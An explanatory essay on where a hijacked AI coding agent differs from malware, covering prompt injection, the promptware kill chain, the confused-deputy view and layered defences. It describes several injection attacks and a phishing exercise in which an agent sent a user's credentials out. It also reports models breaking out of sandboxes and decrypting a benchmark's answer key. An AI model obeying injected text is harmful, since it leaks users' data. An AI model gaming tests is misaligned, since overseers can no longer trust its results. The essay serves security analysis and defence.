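# Where the boundary lies between a compromised AI agent and ordinary malware

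## What a compromised agent and malware are, and which layers can stop them

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read and write files, run programs and use the network. A compromised agent's actions no longer serve its user, either because an attacker steers it or because the model itself goes wrong. Malware is software made to act against the interests of the owner of the machine it runs on. On a developer's laptop, the two can do much the same damage. Both can use the developer's permissions to read passwords, alter source code and send files to a stranger.

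Malware usually arrives as a program nobody wanted, whereas a compromised agent is a product the user chose and installed. The agent can do harm while its program files stay exactly as the vendor shipped them. How a security team classifies the agent therefore affects how the team responds. If the team treats it as malware, they will look for something to detect and remove. If they treat it as a legitimate program gone wrong, they will keep it and limit what it may do, and must then decide whether the agent's own software can enforce those limits or whether the operating system has to.

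### How an agent works

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, combines the user's request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder, and sends this text to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do one thing, such as run a program or edit a file. The harness does it, appends the result to the text and sends the longer text back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. One request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the main product is often the code left on the machine, while the closing message does little more than confirm the work.

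The model produces text but never acts on the computer directly. The harness turns some of that text into disk and network operations. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent's harness by three jobs: assembling what the model reads, mediating the use of tools and authorising actions.

The harness also determines how much power the agent has. It runs as an ordinary process under the user's account. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that coding agents, once installed, inherit the account's file access, stored credentials and network access. An operating system normally grants permissions by account, so without further measures it doesn't distinguish between the agent opening a file and the user opening it.

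Many products narrow this by setting a workspace, a folder in which the agent may write, but the restriction is often incomplete. In the Codex configuration that Zhu and colleagues describe, the agent can still read most of the disk. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the product's own tool for running commands. Tools that other software supplies through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside services, have to enforce their own limits.

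### Malware, persistence and what defenders look for

The US standards agency NIST has a widely used official definition of malware. Its *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* describes it as a program that somebody covertly inserts into another program, intending to destroy data, run something harmful or otherwise undermine the security of the victim's machine. A hijacked coding agent fits this definition poorly, because the user installed it openly and the attacker inserts text rather than a program. The definition also fits poorly when the model goes wrong without an attacker, because nobody intended the harm.

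Macro viruses, an older category in the same guide, come closer. They are stored in documents, and an application such as a word processor executes them, so harmful content that needs a legitimate program to act on it is not new. But a macro is code in a defined language, which an application can block, whereas a hostile sentence in a text file looks like any other sentence.

Defenders have traditionally looked for a file, a process or a behaviour. Antivirus software compares files with the characteristics of known malware, a method that NIST rates as highly effective against known specimens but much less effective against customised malware. Other tools monitor which processes are running, which files they open and change, what traffic they send and which settings they alter. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software does this on company laptops, and blocks or reports what looks suspicious.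 It relies partly on process lineage, the record of which program started which.

These methods are poorly suited to detecting a compromised agent. The file is the vendor's genuine product, and the company expects the process to be running. Behaviour is a weak signal too, because a coding agent routinely reads files, starts programs and downloads packages. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, compares a compromised agent to an insider threat, someone who misuses legitimate access while appearing to work normally. In one of its scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed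 every step.

Removing malware also means removing whatever would bring it back. In MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, persistence means the methods adversaries use to keep their access across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. These methods include adding start-up code and changing a configuration. A slightly wider definition is more useful for agents, since there may be no adversary. Persistence is then any change that lets a compromise take effect again after the session or process that made the change has ended. Even a paragraph of text can be persistent if the agent will read it again later.

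### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes three sources of harm.

User misuse occurs when the user directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. For example, the user might have it run a destructive command without understanding what the command does, or tell it to bypass an annoying check. An agent that complies is still serving its user, so it is not compromised in the sense used above, though the distinction may matter little to the employer who owns the laptop.

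Model misbehaviour is when a model takes a harmful action that no one asked for. Anthropic reports that its own models have broken out of a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and worked out which benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key. The company does not expect better models to solve the problem. Stronger models misread situations and make mistakes less often than weak ones, but they are better at finding ways around a restriction, including ways that nobody thought to forbid.

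Outside attackers reach the agent through its tools, its files or the network. They can use conventional exploits against the harness, but the method specific to agents is prompt injection, in which the model follows text as an instruction although the text's author had no right to instruct it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who might hide a sentence in a CV telling the screening system to approve the candidate. The post traces the weakness to the way language models work. A model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything before it, and has no built-in boundary between instructions and data of the kind a database can enforce. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark passages as data, but David C doubts that such measures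 will ever remove the weakness completely.

In practice the sources overlap. An attacker can persuade a user to paste in a prompt, which gives the hostile instruction the user's authority. An outsider's weak attempt can also succeed because of the model's bad judgement.

### The layers

The model is the innermost layer. It receives the whole conversation, including any hostile text, and can refuse to produce a harmful tool call. It is the only layer that works with the meaning of a request, but its refusals are probabilistic. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after a hundred attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

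The next layer is the harness, which every tool call passes through before it runs. The harness can refuse the call, alter it or ask the user, but it has much less control over what a program does after it starts. Products differ widely in which controls they have and which they turn on by default. Zhu and colleagues examined 40 harnesses for ten kinds of mechanism, including network restrictions, lists of permitted commands and filters for injected instructions. Of the 400 combinations of harness and mechanism, they confirmed 205 as present, but 109 of those were off until the user enabled them. They found 83 absent and could not determine the remaining 112, a problem that was worst among closed-source products.

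Zhu and colleagues also measured the effect of turning off a harness's approval requests. They planted misleading instructions in the environments of two coding tasks and ran six harnesses on them. When a second language model reviewed permission requests, 29.2% of the attackers' intended effects occurred, compared with 95.6% when approvals were skipped. Skipping approvals also raised the share of legitimate requirements the agents met from 77.1% to 95.4%, which helps explain why people turn approvals off. A human reviewer might do better or worse than the model, so the 29.2% figure is weak evidence of how well approval by tired developers would work.

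*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the model as an untrusted user and the surrounding software as the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls what each program may do. The paper examines general-purpose assistants of the OpenClaw type, which run on the user's own machine and accept third-party extensions. In many of these, the model's interface, tools, memory and file access share one zone of trust. This is a structural weakness, because the component that is supposed to enforce a rule has no protection from the component it restricts.

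A kernel sandbox enforces limits outside the harness. Programs must go through the kernel to open a file or a connection, and the kernel checks each request against the limits the sandbox has set for that process. Because the kernel handles paths, processes and network addresses, it can refuse a write outside the workspace regardless of the model's output, but it has no information about whether a permitted write is a good idea. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found operating-system sandboxes in Codex and Gemini CLI, while Mistral Vibe relied on permission rules that the operating system didn't enforce, and Aider relied on a yes-or-no confirmation.

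A virtual machine goes further by giving the agent a simulated computer with its own kernel and files. The hypervisor, the software that runs the simulation, exposes only those folders and connections on the laptop that the user has chosen to share. A compromised agent can still damage whatever the user shares.

EDR works separately from this sequence. It runs on the laptop and observes processes, files and connections across all programs, so it can link events that no single application would connect, and it can stop a process or raise an alarm. It cannot see inside a virtual machine. When corporate customers asked why their EDR could not look inside Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the company answered that the isolation that contains the agent also keeps the security software out. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not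 live monitoring. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that coding agents log their actions for later review but do not detect suspicious patterns, so their own records do not fill the gap.

### One laptop, four outcomes

Suppose a developer runs a coding agent on a laptop, and the agent is allowed to write only to one project folder. The developer asks it to work on a repository, a shared collection of source code, and an attacker has planted instructions in one of the repository's text files. A malware scan finds nothing because the repository contains no malicious program. The agent reads the file and starts following the attacker's instructions. It might then attempt any of the following.

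- (a) It sends a secret, such as the key to a cloud account, out over the network during the session. Nothing need remain on the disk afterwards. Which layer could stop that, if the agent needs some network access to do its job?
- (b) It leaves a file in the project folder that the developer's editor later runs. This is a handoff file: the agent writes it inside its limits, and software outside those limits acts on it. Which layer could object, when the write is permitted and the program that eventually runs is the editor?
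- (c) It adds a start-up entry, so that the operating system launches a program at the next login. Malware has long done the same. Does the limit on where the agent may write settle the matter, and who enforces that limit?
- (d) It changes its own standing instructions, the text that the harness loads at the start of every session. Which layer could tell a hostile edit from the ordinary upkeep that users want agents to do?

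Three views of the compromised agent lead to different defences. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that the hijacking text is a kind of malware, which they call promptware, and that defenders should fight it at every stage of an attack. David C describes the agent as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted program that others can talk into misusing its authority. This view calls for restricting what the agent may do at each tool call, using rules that do not depend on the model. Anthropic puts containment by the operating system or a virtual machine first, arguing that only a boundary outside the model still holds when the model's judgement fails.

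## The view that a hijacked agent is a kind of malware

Brodt and colleagues treat the hijacking text as the malware and the agent as closer to the infected machine. In the January 2026 version of their paper, they define promptware as any text, image or audio input given to an application built on a language model "with the intent of exploiting the LLM" and turning the application's permissions to malicious use. A security team that takes this view looks for the hostile text and anything the agent changed because of it, and can keep the agent once both are gone.

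The wording of the 10 February revision is more cautious. In the January title, prompt injections had evolved into "a multi-step malware", whereas in the revision they have evolved into a "malware delivery mechanism". In the new abstract, Brodt and colleagues call promptware a class of "malware execution mechanism". The new wording fits attacks in which hostile text leads an agent to install an ordinary malicious program. It fits less well when the agent emails the user's files to a stranger, because the text then has no malicious program to deliver.

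In both versions of this view, the term "prompt injection" is too narrow to name the whole attack, because it describes how an attacker gets in and leaves out everything that happens afterwards.

### Seven stages

A kill chain describes an attack as a series of stages so that defenders can see where they might interrupt it. Brodt and colleagues adapt the kill chain that the defence contractor Lockheed Martin published in 2011. Security teams already know the names of their stages, but several mean something different when the "program" is a passage of text.

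The attacker gains initial access through prompt injection, either by typing the hostile text in or by planting it in a web page, email or document that the application fetches. One poisoned page can reach everyone whose application retrieves it.

Privilege escalation normally means that an intruder moves from an ordinary account to an administrator's. A model has no accounts, so Brodt and colleagues use the term for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something it was trained to refuse. In this sense, an attacker's privileges are the requests the model will carry out.

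Reconnaissance comes next, after the break-in, whereas conventional intruders usually study a target first. The injected text gets the model to reveal which tools, files and services it can reach. Brodt and colleagues point out in their essay for the website Lawfare that this stage depends on the model's ability to reason about its surroundings, which the attacker exploits.

Persistence depends on where the hostile text is stored. Text in an archive, such as a mailbox, takes effect only if a later search retrieves it, which becomes less likely as newer messages arrive. Text in an assistant's long-term memory is more dependable for the attacker because the application loads it every time. In command and control, an optional stage, the agent keeps fetching new instructions from a place the attacker controls, so the attacker can change the plan later.

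Lateral movement means spreading to other users, applications or devices. Conventional malware often needs stolen passwords or a network flaw to do this, but promptware can travel along connections that users set up on purpose. In *Here Comes the AI Worm*, a study that Brodt and colleagues cite, an email assistant copied hostile text into its outgoing messages, where the recipients' assistants could read it.

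Actions on objective are the actions that achieve the attacker's goal, such as stealing data, making a fraudulent payment or running a program on the victim's computer. The damage depends on which tools the application has, what those tools are allowed to do, and how often the application acts without asking for approval.

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) had already demonstrated much of this on Google's Gemini assistants, using their own accounts. In one of their 14 scenarios, hostile text in a calendar invitation led Google Assistant to open Zoom and stream video of a user who had only asked about upcoming meetings. Brodt and colleagues find five of the seven stages in this attack, all except reconnaissance and command and control.

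Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers meant to detect injected instructions. The classifiers address initial access, while the other two changes can still help after the hostile text has reached the model.

### What the 36 cases show

Brodt and colleagues sorted 36 studies and incidents by the stages each one reached. They describe the cases as prominent and affecting production systems, but they give no rules for selecting cases or deciding when a case has reached a stage.

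The paper gives inconsistent totals for the cases that cross four or more stages. The abstract has "at least twenty-one" and the introduction at least fifteen. The counts by period settle the matter:

| Period | Cases | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Share with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 58% |
| 2025 to early 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 71% |
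| Total | 36 | 14 | 13 | 9 | 61% |

The correct figure is 22. Fifteen is the count for 2025 and early 2026 alone, and "at least twenty-one" is true but one short of the full count. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) repeats the abstract's number, citing 21 of 36.

The table shows the average number of stages per attack rising from 2.7 in 2023 to 3.75 in 2024, and then only to about 3.95. Nearly all of the growth comes from the comparison with 2023, which has three cases. This supports a weaker claim than Brodt and colleagues' conclusion that attacks have grown from two or three stages to "routinely" four or more. If the coders had found one more stage in just two of the three-stage attacks from 2024, the share of attacks with at least four stages would have been 75% that year, higher than in the later period. Lateral movement rises more steadily, from none of three cases to three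 of 12 and then eight of 21, as one would expect when vendors connect assistants to more services.

The coding is also generous. Any attack that gets in and achieves something already has two stages. The calendar invitation is coded as initial access, and also as persistence because it stays in the calendar, although the attacker did nothing extra to keep it there. An attack coded as having four stages can therefore be much simpler than a four-stage intrusion into a company network.

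Kodem, which sells application security software, raised this problem in *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), a critique of the January version. It asked whether two analysts would classify the same incident the same way, and complained that Brodt and colleagues mix reproducible research with media reports and blog posts. That matters for one of their examples of financial harm, the 2025 theft of about 55 ether, then worth roughly $105,000, from a cryptocurrency trading agent called AiXBT. The thief had broken into the agent's dashboard and queued commands there, which looks more like the abuse of a stolen login than prompt injection.

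No case in the set goes beyond five of the seven stages. Reconnaissance appears once, and command and control through prompts alone appears twice. The January version had only five stages, and Brodt and colleagues reported that several attacks had completed them all. They added the other two stages in February.

Many of the 36 cases are demonstrations by researchers, who have reason to take them as far as they will go, so the table is better evidence of what products allow than of what criminals do. Some evidence about criminals has appeared since. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing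 tools for such attacks. A large worm was still a prediction in August 2026, when *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, by the security writer Miessler, suggested it as one form the first big AI hack could take.

### Where promptware stops

Brodt and colleagues limit promptware to attacks that work in the application's space, where a model interprets the text and the application then acts with permissions it already holds. Even when the target is an AI product, they exclude command injection, an older attack in which hostile input reaches the operating system's command interpreter. They also exclude memory-corruption exploits, which overwrite part of a running program's memory so that the processor executes the attacker's code.

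This distinction is easy to apply to a chatbot that can only search and write, but harder to apply to a coding agent, because running commands is part of the agent's normal work. An attacker can use a tool call to get from the application's space to the operating system's, without exploiting a software flaw.

Brodt and colleagues describe several attacks that cross over in this way, including one on Claude's computer-use feature and one on the coding agent Devin. In both, the injected text led the agent to run a conventional remote-control program, which gave the attacker persistence and a control channel. The model served only as the way in. Defenders can look for an ordinary malicious program, with a file and a process.

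On the developer's laptop, outcome (a), sending out a secret, can take place entirely in the application's space. Outcome (c), the start-up entry, ends as a kind of operating system change that security teams have dealt with for decades. The promptware label is most useful for outcome (a), where no conventional malware appears.

### Assuming that the attacker gets in

The practical advice in the Lawfare essay is to assume that initial access will succeed and to break the chain later. Experiments on existing defences support this assumption. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 78 papers with tests of eight defences, found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time.

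Brodt and colleagues review many measures for the later stages. An application can ask the user before it writes to long-term memory, which interferes with persistence. It can limit the agent at each step to the tools that step requires, which makes lateral movement harder. A filter can compare incoming and outgoing text for signs that a message is copying itself. An administrator can counter the final stage by running the agent's actions in a sandbox, or by planting decoy secrets that raise an alarm when somebody reads or sends them. A decoy would not prevent outcome (a), but it could alert the developer to the theft.

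They rate each measure by whether it prevents an attack, makes it less likely or limits the damage afterwards, and by the burden of using, installing and maintaining it. They ran no experiments, so the ratings are their own judgements based on the literature. They conclude that every measure that can prevent an attack outright makes the product significantly less usable.

They also find that researchers have worked mostly on the first two stages. They count three measures against lateral movement, three against command and control, seven against actions on objective, and none against reconnaissance. A defender who follows the advice to concentrate on later stages will therefore find fewer tools there.

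Defenders can also use a kill chain to monitor the sequence of an agent's actions, since each action may look harmless alone. Coding agents routinely read credentials and send data to web services, but when the first is closely followed by the second, it is worth checking. Narayan and colleagues designed a monitor that does this for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. It would assign each tool call to a probable attack stage, look across the last ten calls, and warn or block when they appear to progress through an attack. They traced five scenarios from the research literature through the design on paper. Legitimate work also involves reading data and then sending it, so the monitor could interrupt that work too, but nobody knows how often because they have not built it.

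### Where the analogy strains

Kodem accepts the idea of a chain but considers the word "malware" imprecise, partly because promptware has no executable binary. Brodt and colleagues had already answered this objection, arguing that natural language "has become the malicious code itself". That is reasonable as a definition, since macro viruses also need an application to run them.

It doesn't help with detection, though, because an attacker can word the same request in any number of ways. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, recommends that analysts record the attacker's aim, such as which tool the text is meant to trigger and to what effect, and treat differently worded attacks with the same aim as one technique. This lets investigators group incidents, but somebody must interpret each text first, which is much harder than comparing files.

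A conventional program usually does the same thing each time it runs on the same system, but a model may follow a malicious instruction once and ignore it the next time. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge this difference when they compare promptware with older attacks. McHugh suggests recording a range of success rates for each attack instead of marking it as working or not working. One failed attempt to reproduce an attack is therefore weak evidence that the text is safe.

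Promptware also depends on its host more than most malware does. Hostile text does nothing unless some application gives it to a model. If the developer uninstalls the agent, a poisoned file in the repository becomes inert, at least until another agent reads it. Brodt and colleagues partly accept this point when they describe persistence in an archive as probabilistic. *SoK* (2026), a survey that classifies prompt injections by how their text is constructed, excludes persistence and lateral movement from its scheme because it treats them as part of the attack's life cycle. An analyst can find the code that makes a conventional worm spread in the worm itself, whereas the spread of promptware depends in large part on how the victim's applications store and share text.

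The most consequential disagreement concerns privilege escalation. Kodem argues that the privilege boundary lies in what the surrounding system authorises, not in what the model is willing to do, and that many damaging failures need no jailbreak. Kodem worries that teams who concentrate on jailbreaks will train the model to refuse more and leave its permissions unchanged. Brodt and colleagues accept that some attacks need no jailbreak, writing that initial access is enough if the model would have carried out the request anyway. The two sides are closer than their vocabulary suggests, since Brodt and colleagues also recommend tighter permissions, and Kodem advises teams to assume initial access and design for containment.

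McHugh deals with the ambiguity by splitting the stage into alignment bypass, which overcomes a refusal, and capability abuse, which gets an agent to use permissions it already has. McHugh's example of capability abuse is EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which a malicious email caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak data. Copilot already had legitimate access to that data, so the attacker didn't need to gain more. An analyst can usefully describe the email as malware, but to limit the damage from the next one, an administrator has to restrict what data Copilot can read and where it can send that data.

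## The view that it is a trusted program misusing its authority, to be restrained at each tool call

In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot was what security engineers call a confused deputy. Such a program holds authority given to it for one purpose, and an outsider who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for another. On this view, the remedy is to restrain the agent at each tool call.

### The original confused deputy

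The name "confused deputy" comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts that the company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a runnable form, collected statistics about its own use. The engineers let it write to any file in its home directory so it could save these statistics, but the billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the records.

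The compiler had no bug in the usual sense, and nobody had tampered with it. Hardy's diagnosis is that it ran with authority from two sources, the customer who started it and the company that installed it, and could not indicate which one a given write relied on. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some programs needed more than two. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and they contained fourteen logical operators when Hardy last wrote them down.

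Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that identify a resource and authorise the holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the company would give it a separate one for the statistics file. A customer with no right to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later defined freedom from such attacks formally and related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence trusted results. Some of the agent defences below try to enforce that property.

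### Why a language model is harder to fix

David C applies Hardy's idea to agents through a comparison with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form reaches a database and runs as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. Progress was still slow. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults made it rare only after a decade of breaches.

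Capabilities could have fixed Tymshare's compiler, but a language model doesn't separate instructions from data and has no equivalent of the parameterised query. David C concludes that the designer should assume that anyone who can get text to the model can use all the model's tools, and should put the limits in ordinary code. An organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do that job without a language model.

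David C also repeats a rule from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading email from strangers could then use only the tools a stranger may use. The rule suits an email assistant better than a coding agent, which would lose the ability to run programs whenever it opened a public repository.

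### The payment the user wanted and the one the attacker wanted

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, and hidden text in the invoice directs the money to someone else. The kernel can't distinguish this payment from the one the user intended. In both cases, the same process sends encrypted data to the same bank over a connection the user has permitted, so a sandbox can only allow both or block both. The harness, however, receives the payment as a structured request with a recipient and an amount. It can compare the recipient with the user's address book, ask the user, or trace where the account number came from. This is the best argument for putting controls at the tool call.

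Restraining an agent at each tool call works only if the harness has some independent record of what the user wanted. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that keeps rewriting an injection according to whether earlier versions succeeded. They sorted users' requests into three groups: those that gave the action and all its details, those that gave the action but left the details to a document, and those that left even the action to the document. Attacks succeeded far more often on the last group. If a user tells an agent to do whatever a to-do file says, a hostile entry in that file becomes part of the request. Ma and colleagues note that people typically leave at least the details open.

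### Asking the user

The oldest control is the permission prompt. When the model requests an action that the settings don't already permit, the harness pauses, displays the request and runs the action only if the user agrees. At launch, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could read files without approval but needed it to write files, run commands or use the network. Users can still approve an action without thinking about it.

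According to Anthropic, users approved about 93% of prompts, and approval fatigue appeared within weeks. The 93% is weak evidence of carelessness, since most requests were presumably harmless and an attentive user would have approved those too. A better measure would be the share of harmful requests that users approved, which Anthropic does not give. In its usage data, experienced users approve requests automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching for the agent to go off course, which becomes harder as commands grow longer and people run several agents at once.

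Prompts also reduce how much work gets completed, as Zhu and colleagues' experiment with approvals showed. One response is to prompt less often. Anthropic, for example, cut prompts by 84% by adding a kernel sandbox. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, recommends automatically approving safe, frequent actions and keeping human approval for rare, irreversible ones. For those, the user could confirm with a passkey tied to the specific request. This would stop the agent from simulating or reusing an approval, but a tired user could still confirm the wrong action.

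### Lists and classifiers

An allowlist takes routine decisions away from the user. The harness compares each request with fixed rules about which actions are allowed on which resources, and refuses anything the rules don't cover. No wording of an injection can change the outcome, because the comparison doesn't involve the model. An injection can still trigger any action the rules permit, and the rules have to permit ordinary work. Administrators who keep adding exceptions may end up with something like Hardy's fourteen operators.

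Some defences choose the allowed tools separately for each task. Tool Filter has the model select the tools it needs at the start, then removes the rest. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. They counted 152 successful injections against an unprotected agent and 20 against one with Tool Filter. An attack can still succeed if it needs only tools that the task also needs. In Ma and colleagues' tests, five defences nearly stopped the benchmark's fixed attacks on one model. The rewritten attacks weakened the protection of all five except Progent, which restricts tool calls to those that follow from the user's request.

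Classifiers are models trained or instructed to label text as safe or unsafe, and some screen what the agent reads. In a test by Ma and colleagues, a classifier of this kind called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded once the benchmark's simulated attacker could rewrite them. The attacker had no access to the model or the classifier and was told only whether each attempt had worked.

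Other classifiers assess the action the agent proposes to take. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces many of the user's approvals with a classifier, stops about 83% of overeager actions, in which the model goes beyond what the user asked, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Because the 83% figure covers overeager actions, it is little evidence of how well auto mode stops attacks. Anthropic recommends auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for it.

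These classifiers are models that read text an attacker may have influenced. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the ones in Claude Code and Codex. They simulated five kinds of failure in each, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection, and the harness blocked the action in all ten cases. When the classifiers were working, Codex's approved 30 of 30 harmless actions and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15. But both classifiers receive text that the agent controls, and Codex stores the verdict in a file that the agent can write. Li and colleagues did not try to persuade either classifier to approve a harmful action, so they did not measure how easily an attacker could exploit this structural weakness.

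A classifier's mistakes can also help the attacker. Willison (2026) relayed a case in which auto mode let a malicious process start. Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the process, but auto mode blocked the command.

### What 0.1% means over many attempts

The model's own resistance to hostile text backs up all these checks. In the Gray Swan tests of Claude Opus 4.7, attackers succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5–6% of the time with 100. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, well above the measured figure.

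Rounding could explain the whole gap. A true rate of 0.06% would round to 0.1%, and over 100 independent attempts it gives 5.8%. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent. If some situations are nearly immune and others are weak, repeated attempts mostly fail where earlier ones did, which lowers the overall success rate. Adaptation raises it, because the attacker learns from each failure.

The success rate of attacks on a model depends on the setting, so a developer can't assume that a rate measured in one product will hold in another. VentureBeat reported test results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. A single attempt against an agent operating a graphical interface without added safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 78% by the eighth attempt, but the measured rate reached 78.6%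 only by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without added safeguards.

An attacker also does not need to target a specific person. If ten thousand agents read a page containing the same malicious instructions and each has a 0.1% chance of following them, about ten will follow them.

### When the user pastes in the attack

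All these rates are for hostile text from outside. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, in what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

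Anthropic says its model-level defences check for departures from what the user asked, and here the user had supplied the instruction. It adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing. The result doesn't contradict the 0.1% figure, because the two tests measure different things. But it shows a limit of the confused-deputy account, which depends on separating the attacker's request from the user's, because here the request had the user's full authority. Anthropic concludes that only limits on which files the agent can reach and where it can send data would have worked.

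### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

More ambitious designs assume that a model will obey hostile text, so they keep all such text away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison proposed the basic arrangement, called Dual LLM, in 2023. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) names two systems that implement it, CaMeL and FIDES.

In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, the planning model receives only the user's request. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), this model writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When a step requires reading an email or a web page, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and extracts the required value, such as an account number. The interpreter stores the value in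 a variable with a record of its origin. Before each tool call, it checks those records against the security policy.

For the poisoned invoice, the planning model would write a program that fetches the invoice, extracts the account number and pays it. Hidden text in the invoice can't add a step, because a second model reads the invoice and doesn't write the program. The text can still make that second model extract the wrong account number. The last check would stop the payment if somebody had written a policy that accepts only account numbers from the user's address book.

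FIDES, which Costa and colleagues designed at Microsoft, attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label records whether an untrusted party could have written it, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of every source. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. Ordinary code then enforces two rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision, and it may send information only to people who may read it.

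Applied strictly, the first rule would leave an agent unable to act once it had read one email, because every later decision would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted content in variables that the planning model can pass along without seeing their contents. If the planning model needs to know something about the content, it can ask an isolated model and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a short list. An attacker who controls a yes-or-no answer can still make it false but cannot put an instruction in it.

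The formal guarantee is called explicit secrecy. If two states of the agent's data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, differ only in their secrets, and *g* is the sequence of operations the agent carries out, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) must look the same to an outside observer. This covers direct copying of secrets, but not what the observer might infer from the agent's choice of operations or their timing. It also doesn't ensure that the work is correct, because hostile text in an email can still cause the isolated model to return an empty summary.

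The second rule would apply even in the phishing exercise. If the credentials file is labeled as readable only by the employee, the agent can't send its contents to a stranger, whoever typed the request. The first rule alone would allow the transfer, because FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted.

### The cost in completed tasks

FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo tests when its policies were on. Without them, 21 attacks succeeded, so most of the assurance comes from these fixed checks. The result also depended on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks used, but a company labelling its own data has no list of the fields attackers will use.

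They also measured the percentage of tasks that agents built on the model GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent with the policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES with the policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, meaning that its completion rate was eight percentage points higher than that of an agent working under the same policies. Its rate was 34 points lower than the unprotected agent's.

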